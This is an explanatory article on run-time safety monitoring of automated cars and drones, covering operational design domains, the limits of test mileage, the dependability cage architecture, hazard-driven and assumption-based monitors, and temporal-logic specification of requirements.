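# Run-time monitoring of autonomous systems for operation outside tested conditions

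## Why must an autonomous system be checked after it has passed its tests?

A run-time monitor is software that observes a system while it operates and reports when a stated condition fails. Engineers build them for autonomous systems, which are machines that sense their surroundings and choose their own actions. Most of the work concerns automated cars, though drones, aircraft and delivery robots raise the same problem.

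Suppose engineers train an automated car's camera software on many pictures of pedestrians standing or walking, and the car then passes tests among pedestrians doing the same. Some months later, it comes upon a person lying in the road. No part of the car is broken, and the software has a "pedestrian" category, but nobody has evidence of what the software will do in this case. It could label the person correctly, mistake them for debris, or produce no label at all. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged version of this case with an actor and a test car.

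A requirement states what the system must or must not do. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) gives one for a lane-change assistant: it must not start a move to the left while a vehicle in that lane is closing from behind at more than 5 metres per second. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system is designed for, which for this assistant means German highways. An ODD can also specify weather, light, hours of the day or particular streets. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, defines part of its ODD as an area on a map of Northern California, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger area in November 2025. Test coverage is the share of the situations possible inside the ODD that tests have exercised. That share may be fairly high for a lane-change assistant on a highway, but nobody can calculate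 it for a car in San Francisco because nobody can count the possible situations.

### Outside the domain, untested, or handled wrongly

When an automated car does something alarming, at least three different things may have happened, and people often run them together.

The car may have left its operational design domain (ODD), or reached a place that the ODD should have excluded. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA recorded that Waymo's interim remedy was to update the cars' maps and tighten the weather limits on their operation, so some weather in which they used to drive is now outside the ODD. To check whether a car is outside its ODD, a monitor compares the current road type, position, weather and time with a written list. This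 requires good sensors and a good list, but almost no knowledge of how the driving software works.

The person lying in the road may be on a street that is dry, well lit and inside the approved area, so a comparison with the ODD would find nothing wrong. An ODD normally specifies roads and weather, but not the postures of pedestrians. Only a comparison with a record of what development covered can reveal that such a scene was missing. Aslam and colleagues give a second example, in which software encounters a cyclist doing a wheelie, although every bicycle in its training data was ridden the usual way. Novelty of this kind is not necessarily dangerous. The car may cope perfectly well with a lorry in an odd colour, for example.

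A system can also mishandle situations that its development covered. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. The cars had begun the right response, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation. Comparing the car's behaviour with a requirement ("stay stopped until the arm is in") would have caught the error, but checking conditions against a list of permitted weather or a record of tested scenes would not.

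That last check can also miss failures. If the requirement is to brake for pedestrians, and the monitor takes its list of pedestrians from the same software that failed to see one, the monitor will report no violation while the car drives at a person. A car outside its ODD may also obey every rule for miles before it breaks one. The checks therefore cannot replace one another. The dependability cage, an architecture from researchers at Clausthal University of Technology, combines a monitor for behaviour with a monitor for unfamiliar situations.

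Real incidents are not always easy to classify. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because, according to NHTSA, the software "may allow the vehicle to enter a closed freeway construction zone" and keep driving. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* relays two causes for similar incidents around San Francisco: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding another hazard. The first might be a case of unfamiliar input and the second is a bad decision about a hazard that engineers had plainly considered, but the two would look alike on video.

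The research literature also mixes ODD monitoring with other checks. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes its system as monitoring the ODD, but the two requirements the system checks on board concern collisions with static obstacles and the validity of camera images. Both checks are useful, but a car could pass them on a road outside its ODD.

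### What test miles can prove

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated how long testing would have to run to close the gap.

Let *F* be the chance that a car has a fatal failure in any given mile, and let *R* = 1 − *F* be the chance that it gets through the mile without one. If every mile is an independent trial with the same *R*, the chance of *n* miles in a row without a death is *R*ⁿ. A car that was really no better than *R* would produce so long a clean run only with that probability, so a clean run of *n* miles supports the claim "at least as safe as *R*" with confidence

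*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, which rearranges to *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, uses the 2013 US traffic death rate as its benchmark. There were 32,719 deaths that year, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, so *F* is 0.0000000109. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no deadlier than this, we divide ln(0.05), about −2.996, by ln(1 − *F*), which is very nearly −*F*. The cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

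This requirement is the minimum, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. By the same binomial reasoning, one death raises it to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

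At the time of the RAND study, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. The evidence is strong for common kinds of crash, which happen often enough to count. The company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) summarises an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Deaths are rarer and so harder to compare, and Waymo's public comparison groups them with serious injuries. Its human benchmarks also leave out freeways. The cars covered these miles in public service, whereas the RAND study asked whether anyone could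 prove their safety before release.

A more awkward problem is that the car keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that today's software and vehicles may differ from the ones that drove many of the recorded miles. The formula treats all *n* miles as trials of one system with one *R*, but after an update the old miles measure a system that is no longer on the road. Strict statistics would require restarting the count at zero, which seems excessive because most of the software usually carries over and a patch for school buses probably leaves lane-keeping alone. But that judgement needs evidence other than the mileage. When engineers retrain a learned component to fix one behaviour, they can change others, and the mile count doesn't show which.

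Even for a system that no longer changes, an average over many miles reveals little about a rare situation. Waymo made corrections after its freeway incidents of May 2026 and resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On November 11, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. A fleet can crash much less than people do and still keep driving into roadworks, because roadworks make up so few of the miles.

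In 2016, neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver detected a white-sided lorry turning across the car's path under a bright sky. According to *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024), the system had been tested successfully over more than 200 million kilometres before that accident.

Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, accelerated tests and tests built around chosen scenarios, all of which cover more situations per hour than ordinary driving does. A simulator can quickly put ten thousand people in the road, but none of them will be lying down unless someone thinks of that case or writes a generator whose range includes it. Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even after all these methods. A run-time monitor is a way to deal with an untested situation at the moment a car meets it.

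### Who watches the road

The importance of such a monitor depends on the degree of automation. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving everywhere). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and is the check on the system. Tesla's Autopilot is the usual example. At level 3, the system monitors the road within its ODD, and the driver may look away but must be ready to take over on request. Mercedes sells such a system for slow freeway traffic. At level 4, nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over, and the system must bring itself to a safe state when it cannot continue. Waymo's robotaxis are level 4 because they drive only on a mapped set of permitted streets, although a 2025 article by Aniculaesei and colleagues places the company at level 5.

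Two international standards govern the safety case for these vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by faults, such as a dead sensor, a flipped memory cell, or a program that departs from its specification. It is based on the assumption that the design would be safe if everything worked as the designers intended. Engineers therefore look for ways in which parts can malfunction, and add redundancy and diagnostics to address them.

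ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when everything functions as intended. It defines "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A camera system has such an insufficiency if it works exactly as built but misses a person lying down. This can happen on a street inside the ODD, so the 2023 paper by Aniculaesei and colleagues is too narrow in tracing such insufficiencies to operation outside the ODD.

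Both standards are a poor fit for perception software that learns from examples. Aslam and colleagues argue in 2026 that both presuppose exhaustive, well-defined requirements, which do not exist for learned perception. This criticism may be slightly unfair to ISO 21448, which also covers unknown scenarios. Engineers can state the goal, "detect pedestrians", but they cannot translate it into rules about pixels that hold for every posture, coat and angle of light, so they collect pictures and use an algorithm to fit the software to them.

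A tester can go through a conventional component's specification line by line and find what no test has covered. The nearest thing a learned component has to a specification is its training data, which includes no record of what is missing. Images of people lying down, for example, can be absent without anyone having decided to leave them out. Because there is no written specification to check against, a monitor for unfamiliar situations often has to measure some kind of distance from the training data.

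### Why the car cannot always just stop

The obvious response to a monitor's alarm is to brake. A system that goes to a safe state like this after a fault is fail-safe, while a fail-operational system keeps working safely, perhaps with fewer functions or at lower speed. Aniculaesei and colleagues connect this distinction to the SAE levels. At levels 1 and 2, the system only has to be correct in what it does, because a driver does the rest. From level 3 upward, it must also act in every situation, so doing nothing can be a failure.

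Braking to a halt works well enough for a delivery van at walking pace in a car park, but on a motorway it leaves a stationary car in front of traffic arriving at full speed. Aslam and colleagues (2024) give fast highway driving as an example of the many situations in which a safe state is not immediately within reach. A Level 4 car also cannot rely on the other traditional fallback, handing control to the driver. It must therefore keep perceiving and steering until it reaches a place where it can stop safely, even while its own monitor reports that something about its perception or behaviour is no longer trustworthy.

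## How do two monitors work together in one architecture?

The dependability cage began as a way to make simulation more useful. Carmakers were moving tests from the road into simulators to save money, but it was unclear how far simulator results applied to real traffic. Mauritz, Howar and Rausch (2015), in *From Simulation to Operation*, generated run-time monitors from the specifications, test scenarios and simulated components that developers already had. Engineers could run these monitors during a road test to find situations that the simulations had not covered.

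Adina Aniculaesei and others at Clausthal introduced the name "dependability cage" in 2018. Mauritz (2019), in *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles through Seamless Integration of System Development*, worked out the full design for a lane-change assistant on German motorways. In the Clausthal group's plan, which Aslam and colleagues summarised in 2024, engineers build the cage alongside the system and test it in simulation or in a closed area. In operation, the cage monitors the system and records deviations and novel situations, which the engineers use to improve the next version. Mauritz describes a 2011 architecture by Heckmann and others in which "safety cages" block a function's output if it is implausible for, say, the current speed. The Clausthal cage also compares the present situation with what tests have covered.

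Mauritz called the monitor that checks behaviour "qualitative" and the one that checks whether the situation is familiar "quantitative". These names are a little misleading, because neither monitor needs to measure a quantity. For Mauritz, a qualitative property is a condition that the system either meets or violates, and the quantitative scope is the set of contexts in which somebody has established that the system meets it. The 2024 paper renamed the two "function monitor" and "situation monitor", and in 2026 the situation monitor became the "anomaly monitor". "Quantitative" has a different meaning in Schirmer's *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), where a quantitative verdict gives the degree to which a system satisfies or violates a property.

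For some years, projects built the dependability cage without its quantitative monitor. Aniculaesei and colleagues left it out of VanAssist, a delivery-van project, and *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues, 2023) describes a parcel vehicle, shown in Hamburg in 2022, that also lacked it. These projects added a control centre from which a remote operator supervises a fleet, which led to the later name "connected dependability cage". The 2026 version restores the quantitative monitor and limits both monitors to perception, the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects.

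### One lane change, step by step

Suppose a car with a lane-change assistant is following a slow lorry on a motorway while another car approaches fast in the left lane. Let *x* stand for all the input the assistant receives at that moment, including measured positions, speeds and lanes. The assistant's planning function, which Mauritz writes as *f*S, turns *x* into a decision to move left.

The cage receives the same *x* through an interface. Its input abstraction, *f*I, reduces the measurements to an abstract situation, a short description in the vocabulary of the requirements. For the rule about closing speed quoted earlier, this description might contain "vehicle behind in the left lane, closing at more than 5 metres per second". It omits the exact speed and the colour of the car. An output abstraction, *f*O, reduces the assistant's decision to a target lane, here "left".

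The abstract behaviour function, *f*A, then computes which actions would be safe in this abstract situation. It starts from all possible target lanes and strikes out those that a requirement forbids, which in this case leaves "stay" and perhaps "right". It returns a set because several actions may be safe at once, and it does not have to pick the best of them. That makes its job much easier than the planner's. The last component on this side, the conformity oracle, checks whether the actual action belongs to the set. The assistant behaves correctly if, for every input *x*,

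*f*O(*f*S(*x*)) ∈ *f*A(*f*I(*x*)).

Here "left" is not in the set, so the qualitative monitor reports a violation.

Meanwhile, the quantitative monitor compares the same abstract situation with a knowledge base of tested situations. Engineers fill this knowledge base by running the monitors during simulation and keeping the abstract situations from tests that the assistant passed. If the current situation is not in the knowledge base, the monitor reports it as untested, regardless of what the assistant is doing.

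Both monitors send their reports to a reaction component, which has to bring the vehicle into a state of acceptable risk. The cage also records the abstract situation and the situations that led up to it. Engineers can use these recordings to trace a violation to a fault in the requirements, the design or the code, and to rebuild an untested situation as a new simulation test. Mauritz expects recordings from a manufacturer's own test drives to reach the developers within hours to weeks. Recordings from customers' cars could take months or years, unless the cars have a wireless link.

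This arrangement depends on three conditions. First, the abstraction must never give the same description to two situations that call for different behaviour. If it sorted closing speeds only into "below 10" and "above 10" metres per second, nobody could use it to check a limit of 5. Second, the monitors must not slow down the software they observe, for instance by taking processor time from it, because that would change the behaviour they are meant to check. Third, the assistant in the car must be the same version that went through the simulations, so after an update engineers have to repeat all the old tests as well as run the new ones.

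### Four joint verdicts

Under Mauritz's rule for combining the monitors, the system counts as safe at a given moment only if its behaviour is acceptable and the situation has been tested. He discusses the consequences of each monitor's result separately. Combining the two results gives four cases.

| Behaviour | Situation | Response while driving | Work for the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Tested | Carry on | None |
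| Acceptable | Untested | The system may be safe, but there is no evidence for it; a mild measure such as alerting the driver may be enough | Turn the recording into new tests |
| Unacceptable | Tested | Start a safety measure at once | Find the fault, and find out why the simulation did not reveal it |
| Unacceptable | Untested | Start a safety measure at once | Find the fault, and add the situation to the tests |

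A violation in a tested situation contradicts a test that the system passed. The simulation may have been unrealistic, or the abstraction may have given the same description to two situations that differ in an important way. The planner may also have chosen differently this time, since Mauritz notes that it may pick either of two options with equal scores. If an engineer later finds the behaviour acceptable, the requirement itself may be wrong.

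In Mauritz's study, the most common case was acceptable behaviour in an untested situation. He ran both monitors on recordings from two motorways, using a knowledge base of 77 situations from 22 simulated test cases. The A2 recording contained 1,078 distinct abstract situations, of which 1,071 were untested. The qualitative monitor found violations in about 29. Only seven situations had been tested, so at least 22 of those with violations were untested, and about 97% of all the situations were untested but showed acceptable behaviour. On the A39, 959 of 974 situations were untested and about 19 involved violations.

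These are counts of distinct situations, so they don't measure how much of the driving time each verdict would take up. A few common situations could fill most of a journey. Still, a car that braked in every untested situation would have been useless with this knowledge base. Seven more test cases, modelled on the A2 recording, raised the coverage of that drive to over 10%, a large gain for seven tests, but most of the drive remained uncovered. Mauritz's suggestion of alerting the driver makes sense for a driver assistance system, because the driver is watching the road. A level 4 car has nobody to alert, so its designers need either a much fuller knowledge base or a more useful response to unfamiliar situations than an alarm.

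### Why the requirement check needs a partner

The quantitative monitor flags many harmless situations, so it can seem unnecessary. If the behaviour meets every requirement, it may not seem to matter whether anyone has tested the situation.

The problem is that the qualitative monitor assumes the environment conforms to the requirements specification when it judges behaviour, as *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) states. It checks whether the action fits the abstract situation, but not whether the abstract situation matches the actual road. For example, a loose tyre might roll along the left lane when the system's requirements mention only vehicles. The abstraction has no category for the tyre, so the left lane appears empty. Moving left is then in the safe set, so the check passes when the assistant moves left.

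The quantitative monitor in Mauritz's design would pass it too. It works from the same abstract situation, which omits the tyre, and "slow lorry ahead, left lane empty" is surely among the tested cases. Mauritz acknowledges that neither monitor can detect anything the requirements leave out. His quantitative monitor can detect a new arrangement of familiar things, such as a pattern of surrounding traffic that no simulation produced, but not a new kind of thing.

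The move to an anomaly monitor in 2026 therefore changed more than the name. Aslam and colleagues still describe an architecture with a knowledge base of tested abstract scenes, but they implemented a set of learned detectors that check the camera image directly for departures from the training data. These detectors don't depend on anyone having listed tyres. They are less exact than a lookup, however, because their answers depend on a learned measure of difference and a threshold. The two versions of the monitor miss different things, so results from one are weak evidence about the other.

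### Levels, verdicts and fallbacks

Papers on run-time monitoring often describe their designs as hierarchical, and they mean quite different things by it.

Monitors can be placed at different levels of a system. Schirmer, who works on drones at the German Aerospace Center, derives a hierarchy of monitoring properties from aviation regulations and standards. In a drone, a monitor can check a single component, such as a position sensor whose readings jump about, a system formed by several components, or the movement of the whole vehicle. At the mission level, a monitor might compare the flight with the planned route, and at the operation level it might check that the drone stays inside its permitted airspace. Schirmer tested monitors for flight paths and for airspace boundaries. A monitor at one level cannot replace the others, because a drone can follow its route for a while with a failing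 sensor, or cross a boundary with every component working. According to Mauritz, the designers of the 2018 cage similarly meant to put separate cages around control functions, learned functions, subsystems, the complete vehicle and even the environment.

In *Monitoring Hierarchical Systems for Safety Assurance*, Wotawa and Lewitschnig focus on how lower-level monitors pass information to a higher-level monitor, which can then reach a verdict that the lower ones could not. The parcel vehicle in Hamburg did something similar on a small scale. One component checked whether the camera images were valid, and another checked the laser scanner's data for obstacles close to the vehicle. A mode-control component combined their results to choose a driving mode, and the control centre displayed the vehicle's state to an operator. Only the operator could see the whole fleet or release a vehicle from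 its fail-safe mode.

Aslam and colleagues (2026) use "hierarchical" to describe fallbacks that are used in order. Several learned perception models run in parallel on different sensors. If the function monitor detects that one model disagrees with the rest about a nearby object, a voter excludes that model and the car drives on with the others. If the anomaly monitor flags the scene, the learned models may all be unreliable, so a switch selects a simpler method that groups laser points into clusters and fits fixed shapes to them, rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. If that is not enough, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is a controlled stop. The car refers problems it cannot solve to the remote operator, who can send somebody to the spot.

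In principle, this design suits a car that cannot just stop, because each step gives up only as much capability as the fault requires. It also gives each monitor its own response, whereas Mauritz used one joint rule and left the choice of safety measure out of his thesis. Several parts remain unproven, though. A majority vote against one model needs at least three models, but the test car ran only two, so a disagreement led straight to an emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately, had not yet validated the automatic switch to the laser method, and left the interaction between the monitors to future work. It is also unclear how well fixed shapes suit the scenes that trigger the switch. A person lying in the road may not look much like the cylinder that represents a pedestrian, although the laser points should still form a cluster that the car can avoid.

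### Choosing what to monitor, and where

The architecture does not determine which requirements should be monitored. Mauritz chose them from the written requirements of the lane-change assistant, so gaps in those requirements were also gaps in the monitoring. Hazard analysis is a more systematic source because it starts from the harm that engineers want to prevent and works back to its causes.

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Its example is an emergency braking system that warns the driver of an approaching obstacle, then brakes partially in two stages, and finally brakes fully. The analysis starts with a loss, such as death or injury in a collision, and identifies the hazard that could lead to it, in this case too little distance to the obstacle. The engineers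 restate this hazard as a constraint that the car must always keep a safe distance. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the car and look for unsafe control actions, such as failing to send the braking signal when a collision is imminent.

The next step is to identify the possible causes of that failure, which determine where the monitors go. The radar might deliver bad data, which calls for a data monitor at the controller's inputs. A message might arrive late or corrupted, which calls for a network monitor on the communication path. Or the controller might compute the wrong answer from good data, which calls for a functional monitor that compares its inputs with its outputs. The braking system also sends the speed controller a message when it brakes, so that the car stops accelerating. If that message got lost, the brakes and the engine could work against each other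 even though both controllers were working as programmed.

A single monitor around the whole system would eventually detect the shrinking distance to the obstacle. A monitor near the cause can detect the problem earlier, and in emergency braking a fraction of a second may determine whether any response is still possible. Gautham and colleagues evaluated their monitors by injecting faults into a computer model of the braking system.

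Hazard analysis also sets the limits inside the newer cages. If the camera software places a pedestrian 12 metres away and the laser software says 12.4, a threshold is needed to determine whether that counts as a disagreement. Aslam and colleagues derive these thresholds from the hazard analysis and risk assessment that is part of ISO 26262, though one passage of their 2024 paper attributes them to empirical tests instead. Presumably both are needed, since the hazard determines how much error is tolerable and only tests show how much the sensors produce. By the same reasoning, the function monitor compares objects only inside the safe zone around the vehicle, because mismatches about a distant car are frequent and mostly harmless.

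Hazard analysis is limited to the causes that analysts think of. In the example of the rolling tyre, it would improve the requirement check only if somebody had mentioned objects that are not vehicles. Hazard analysis can reduce the work of a monitor for unfamiliar situations, but it can't replace one.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

The 2021 position paper *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, divides the problem differently. Its approach starts from a mathematical proof that the system is safe and checks at run time whether the proof still applies. Every such proof rests on assumptions about the system and its surroundings, and the guarantee holds as long as those assumptions do.

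Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the sea floor and must avoid obstacles without losing the pipe. Software had verified a model of the vehicle, on these assumptions among others:

- A1: the vehicle is in one of the starting states that the proof covers.
- A2: it moves as the model of its dynamics predicts.
- A3: the error in the measured distance to an obstacle stays within a bound.
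- A4: the errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline stay within bounds.
- A5: the detector does not miss obstacles.
- A6: the detector does not report obstacles that are not there.

An alarm at every violated assumption would be too cautious, because some of them matter only at certain times. If the detector currently reports no obstacle, the measured distance to one plays no part in steering, so A3 is irrelevant, and so is A6. If it does report one, A5 is irrelevant. With *d* for "obstacle detected", the guarantee stands when

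(not *d* and A1, A2, A4, A5) or (*d* and A1, A2, A3, A4, A6).

(The formula printed in the paper swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the paper's explanation.) Ruchkin and colleagues find this formula through a process they call "assumption effect analysis", which they model on hazard analysis.

Most of the assumptions concern things that the vehicle cannot observe directly. A3, for example, compares the measured distance with the true distance, which the vehicle does not know. Each monitor therefore estimates the probability that its assumption holds, called its confidence, and the system combines these confidences into one figure. Multiplying them would be correct only if the assumptions were independent, but A3 and A6 tend to fail together because murky water can both spoil the distance measurement and cause false detections. If each has a confidence of 0.9, the probability that both hold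 is 0.81 if they are independent, 0.9 if they always fail together, and 0.8 if they never do. With many assumptions this range becomes much wider, and the designers have to learn the dependencies from simulations or data.

If the estimates are well calibrated and the list of assumptions is complete, the combined figure is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe. The true probability may be higher because a broken assumption need not cause an accident. For example, a strong current may make the vehicle's dynamics model inaccurate without causing any harm.

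The dependability cage's quantitative monitor reports that a situation is new, which may be due to something trivial. An assumption monitor reports which premise of the safety argument has become doubtful, so a designer can choose a suitable response, such as slowing down when the distance estimates are poor. It also estimates how doubtful the premise is, where Mauritz's rule allows only yes or no. However, it watches only the assumptions that somebody has written down, whereas a lookup in a record of tested situations treats everything as unfamiliar until a test has covered it. The hardest part is still estimating whether the obstacle detector is missing something, because the monitor then has to assess a learned component on input that may be unlike its training data, which is the anomaly monitor's task.

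The approaches are similar in that both check assumptions. The cage's qualitative monitor relies on one very broad assumption, that the environment meets the specification, which the quantitative monitor roughly checks. Work at Clausthal has also dealt with assumptions one by one. Aniculaesei's *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems through Design-time Verification* pairs proofs at design time with run-time checks on the environment. The proof is the main obstacle to doing this for a whole car. Mauritz argues that formal proof methods do not scale to complete autonomous vehicles in traffic, and Ruchkin and colleagues had to leave even their underwater vehicle's perception network out of the verified model because it was too complex.

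## How does a monitor check behaviour against requirements?

A computer can check a requirement only if every part of it refers to something the computer can measure or calculate. In the original specification, the lane-change rule quoted earlier said that the assistant "shall be able to consider" vehicles that approach from behind in the left lane at 5 metres per second or more. No measurement can show whether software has considered something, so Mauritz rewrote the rule to fit a fixed pattern that names the action and then each condition separately. The rewritten rule forbids a change to the left lane if a vehicle is in that lane, is behind the car, and has a relative speed of more than 5 metres per second.

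The rewritten sentence changed "at least 5" to "more than 5", and Aniculaesei and colleagues wrote "exceeding" in 2025, but Mauritz's software still counts exactly 5.0 as too fast. The difference hardly matters on a motorway, but a program has to either accept exactly 5.0 or reject it, and a tester who has read the other version of the requirement will report a bug.

### From a sentence to a formula

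Mauritz turned the patterned sentence into first-order logic, which can make statements about individual vehicles and their speeds. His formula has no symbol for time, because the software simply evaluates it again in every processing cycle, for example every 10 milliseconds. Temporal logic makes this repetition part of the formula:

G ( ∃*y* ( left(*y*) ∧ behind(*y*) ∧ *c*(*y*) > 5 ) → ¬*L* )

- G ("globally") means that whatever follows must be true at every moment.
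- ∃*y* means "there is at least one vehicle *y* such that".
- left(*y*) and behind(*y*) are true if *y* is in the left lane and behind the car.
- *c*(*y*) is the speed, in metres per second, at which *y* is closing in.
- ∧ means "and", → means "if ... then", and ¬ means "not".
- *L* is true while the assistant's target lane is the left one.

The formula in Mauritz's thesis leaves out the "behind" condition. As printed, it would forbid a move to the left because a car far ahead in that lane was pulling away at 6 metres per second. This error only makes the monitor too strict, but an error that made it too lenient would let dangerous lane changes through without an alarm.

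Suppose one car is following in the left lane and the monitor checks the rule once a second. The numbers below are invented.

| Time | Closing speed | Target lane | If the rule covers the whole manoeuvre | If the rule covers only its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m/s | own lane | holds | holds |
| 1 s | 4.6 m/s | left | holds | holds |
| 2 s | 5.8 m/s | left | violated | holds |
| 3 s | 6.4 m/s | own lane | holds | holds |

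The formula above gives the fourth column. At 2 seconds the other car is closing too fast and the assistant is still aiming for the left lane, so the rule fails at that moment and, because of G, for the whole trace. But Aniculaesei and colleagues take the rule to mean that the assistant must not *initiate* a lane change. On that reading it did nothing wrong, because it started at 1 second, when the closing speed was 4.6. To express this, an engineer replaces *L* with *L* ∧ ¬Y*L*, where Y means "at the previous moment". The new condition is true when the target lane is the left one now and was not a moment ago. The English sentence allows both readings, so the engineer has to choose one, and it isn't obvious which is better. Abandoning a lane change is easy in its first second but may be dangerous when the car is halfway across the line.

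To check some requirements, a monitor has to store recent data. For example, the same specification requires the indicator to flash for at least one second before the car begins to move sideways. In temporal logic this is G(*S* → H[0,1] *I*), where *S* means that the sideways movement is starting, *I* means that the indicator is on, and H[0,1] means "at every moment of the last second". The monitor needs data from the whole of that second, not just a single snapshot. Operators that look back, such as H, suit a running monitor because the data they need has already arrived.

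A rule that begins with G ("always") could be violated at any moment, so until the drive ends the monitor can only report that it has found no violation so far. If a requirement says only that something must happen eventually, such as overtaking the lorry, the monitor can confirm it once it happens but can never declare it violated, because the car might still do it later. Engineers therefore have to add a deadline, for example "within 30 seconds".

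A car can satisfy a list of prohibitions by doing nothing. In Mauritz's simulations, the monitor passed two of the 24 original test cases that engineers judged to be failures, because the car had broken no rule but had not done what the test was meant to make it do. Doing nothing can itself be dangerous for a car at SAE level 3 or above, so the monitor also needs some requirements that the car do something by a deadline.

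### A margin as well as a verdict

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a version of temporal logic for measured signals such as speeds and distances. It gives both a yes or no and a margin that shows by how much the signals satisfy or violate a requirement. This margin, usually called robustness, is positive if they satisfy the requirement and negative if they violate it.

The margin for the condition *c* ≤ 5 is 5 − *c*. For two conditions joined by "and", it is the smaller of their margins, and for "or" it is the larger. For G, it is the smallest margin across all moments. The lane-change rule is equivalent to "*c* ≤ 5, or the target lane is not the left one". While the assistant keeps to its own lane, the second half is true, which counts as a margin of plus infinity. While it aims for the left lane, the second half is false, which counts as minus infinity, so the margin of the whole condition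 is 5 − *c*.

In the invented trace, the margins at the four moments are therefore ∞, 0.4, −0.8 and ∞. The smallest is −0.8, so the assistant violated the rule by 0.8 metres per second. If the rule covers only the start of the manoeuvre, the result is +0.4. The margin of 0.4 at 1 second also shows how close the assistant was to violating the rule, which a yes-or-no verdict of "holds" does not.

Margins are harder to interpret when a rule mixes units. If a rule requires a gap of more than 30 metres or a closing speed below 5 metres per second, the overall margin is the larger of one margin in metres and another in metres per second. Its size is meaningless until an engineer decides how many metres should count the same as one metre per second, but its sign still correctly shows whether the system meets the rule.

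Radic (2023) used STL for automatic emergency braking on a research vehicle. After reviewing 16 papers on monitoring techniques, Radic chose the tool rtamt and built one passive monitor for each of four safety requirements.

A monitor that reports "−0.8" is still a qualitative monitor in the dependability cage's sense, because the number indicates whether the behaviour meets a requirement. The monitor calculates the number from only the signals and the formula, so the number does not indicate whether development covered the present situation.

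### Generating the monitor from structured English

Translating a requirement by hand can lose a condition at any step, as happened with "behind". NASA's Monitoring ICAROUS project aimed to automate most of the steps. ICAROUS is open-source software that lets an uncrewed aircraft fly beyond its operator's sight, avoid obstacles and keep its distance from other aircraft. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) described the project while it was still in progress.

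Their example is a requirement to stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from an intruding aircraft. An engineer enters it in FRETISH, a restricted form of English with six fields:

1. The *scope* limits the requirement to certain modes, here flight mode.
2. The *condition* can delay the requirement until something becomes true. This example doesn't need one.
3. The *component* is the part of the system that has to comply, here the aircraft.
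4. The word *shall* is fixed.
5. The *timing* is "always".
6. The *response* is the expression that must be true: horizontal distance above 250, or vertical distance above 50.

A tool called FRET describes the entry in words, shows in a diagram when it applies, and translates it into temporal logic. A prototype called Ogma converts the backward-looking version of the formula into the language of Copilot, a monitoring framework, and Copilot generates C code. The generated code allocates no memory while it runs, and its running time is predictable, which matters on a small flight computer. Ogma also generates the program that collects the necessary data from ICAROUS and passes it to the monitor. If the aircraft violates the requirement, the monitor alerts the operator.

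These tools prevent errors of translation, but they cannot correct a wrong sentence. Dutle and colleagues describe the corresponding ICAROUS setting as 250 feet horizontally "and" 50 feet vertically, which is how most people would put it. With "and" in the formula, the monitor would raise an alarm about an aircraft two miles away at the same altitude. An engineer might notice the mistake in FRET's diagram. (Here too, "at least 250" in the sentence has become "more than 250" in the formula.)

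Each variable in a formula must also correspond to something measured on the aircraft. FRET accepts any variable name, so an engineer can write a correctly formed requirement about a distance that no part of ICAROUS measures. Dutle and colleagues planned to list every signal that ICAROUS provides and restrict requirements to that list. They also wanted to generate requirements from existing settings. A maximum altitude setting, for example, implies that the aircraft must never fly higher.

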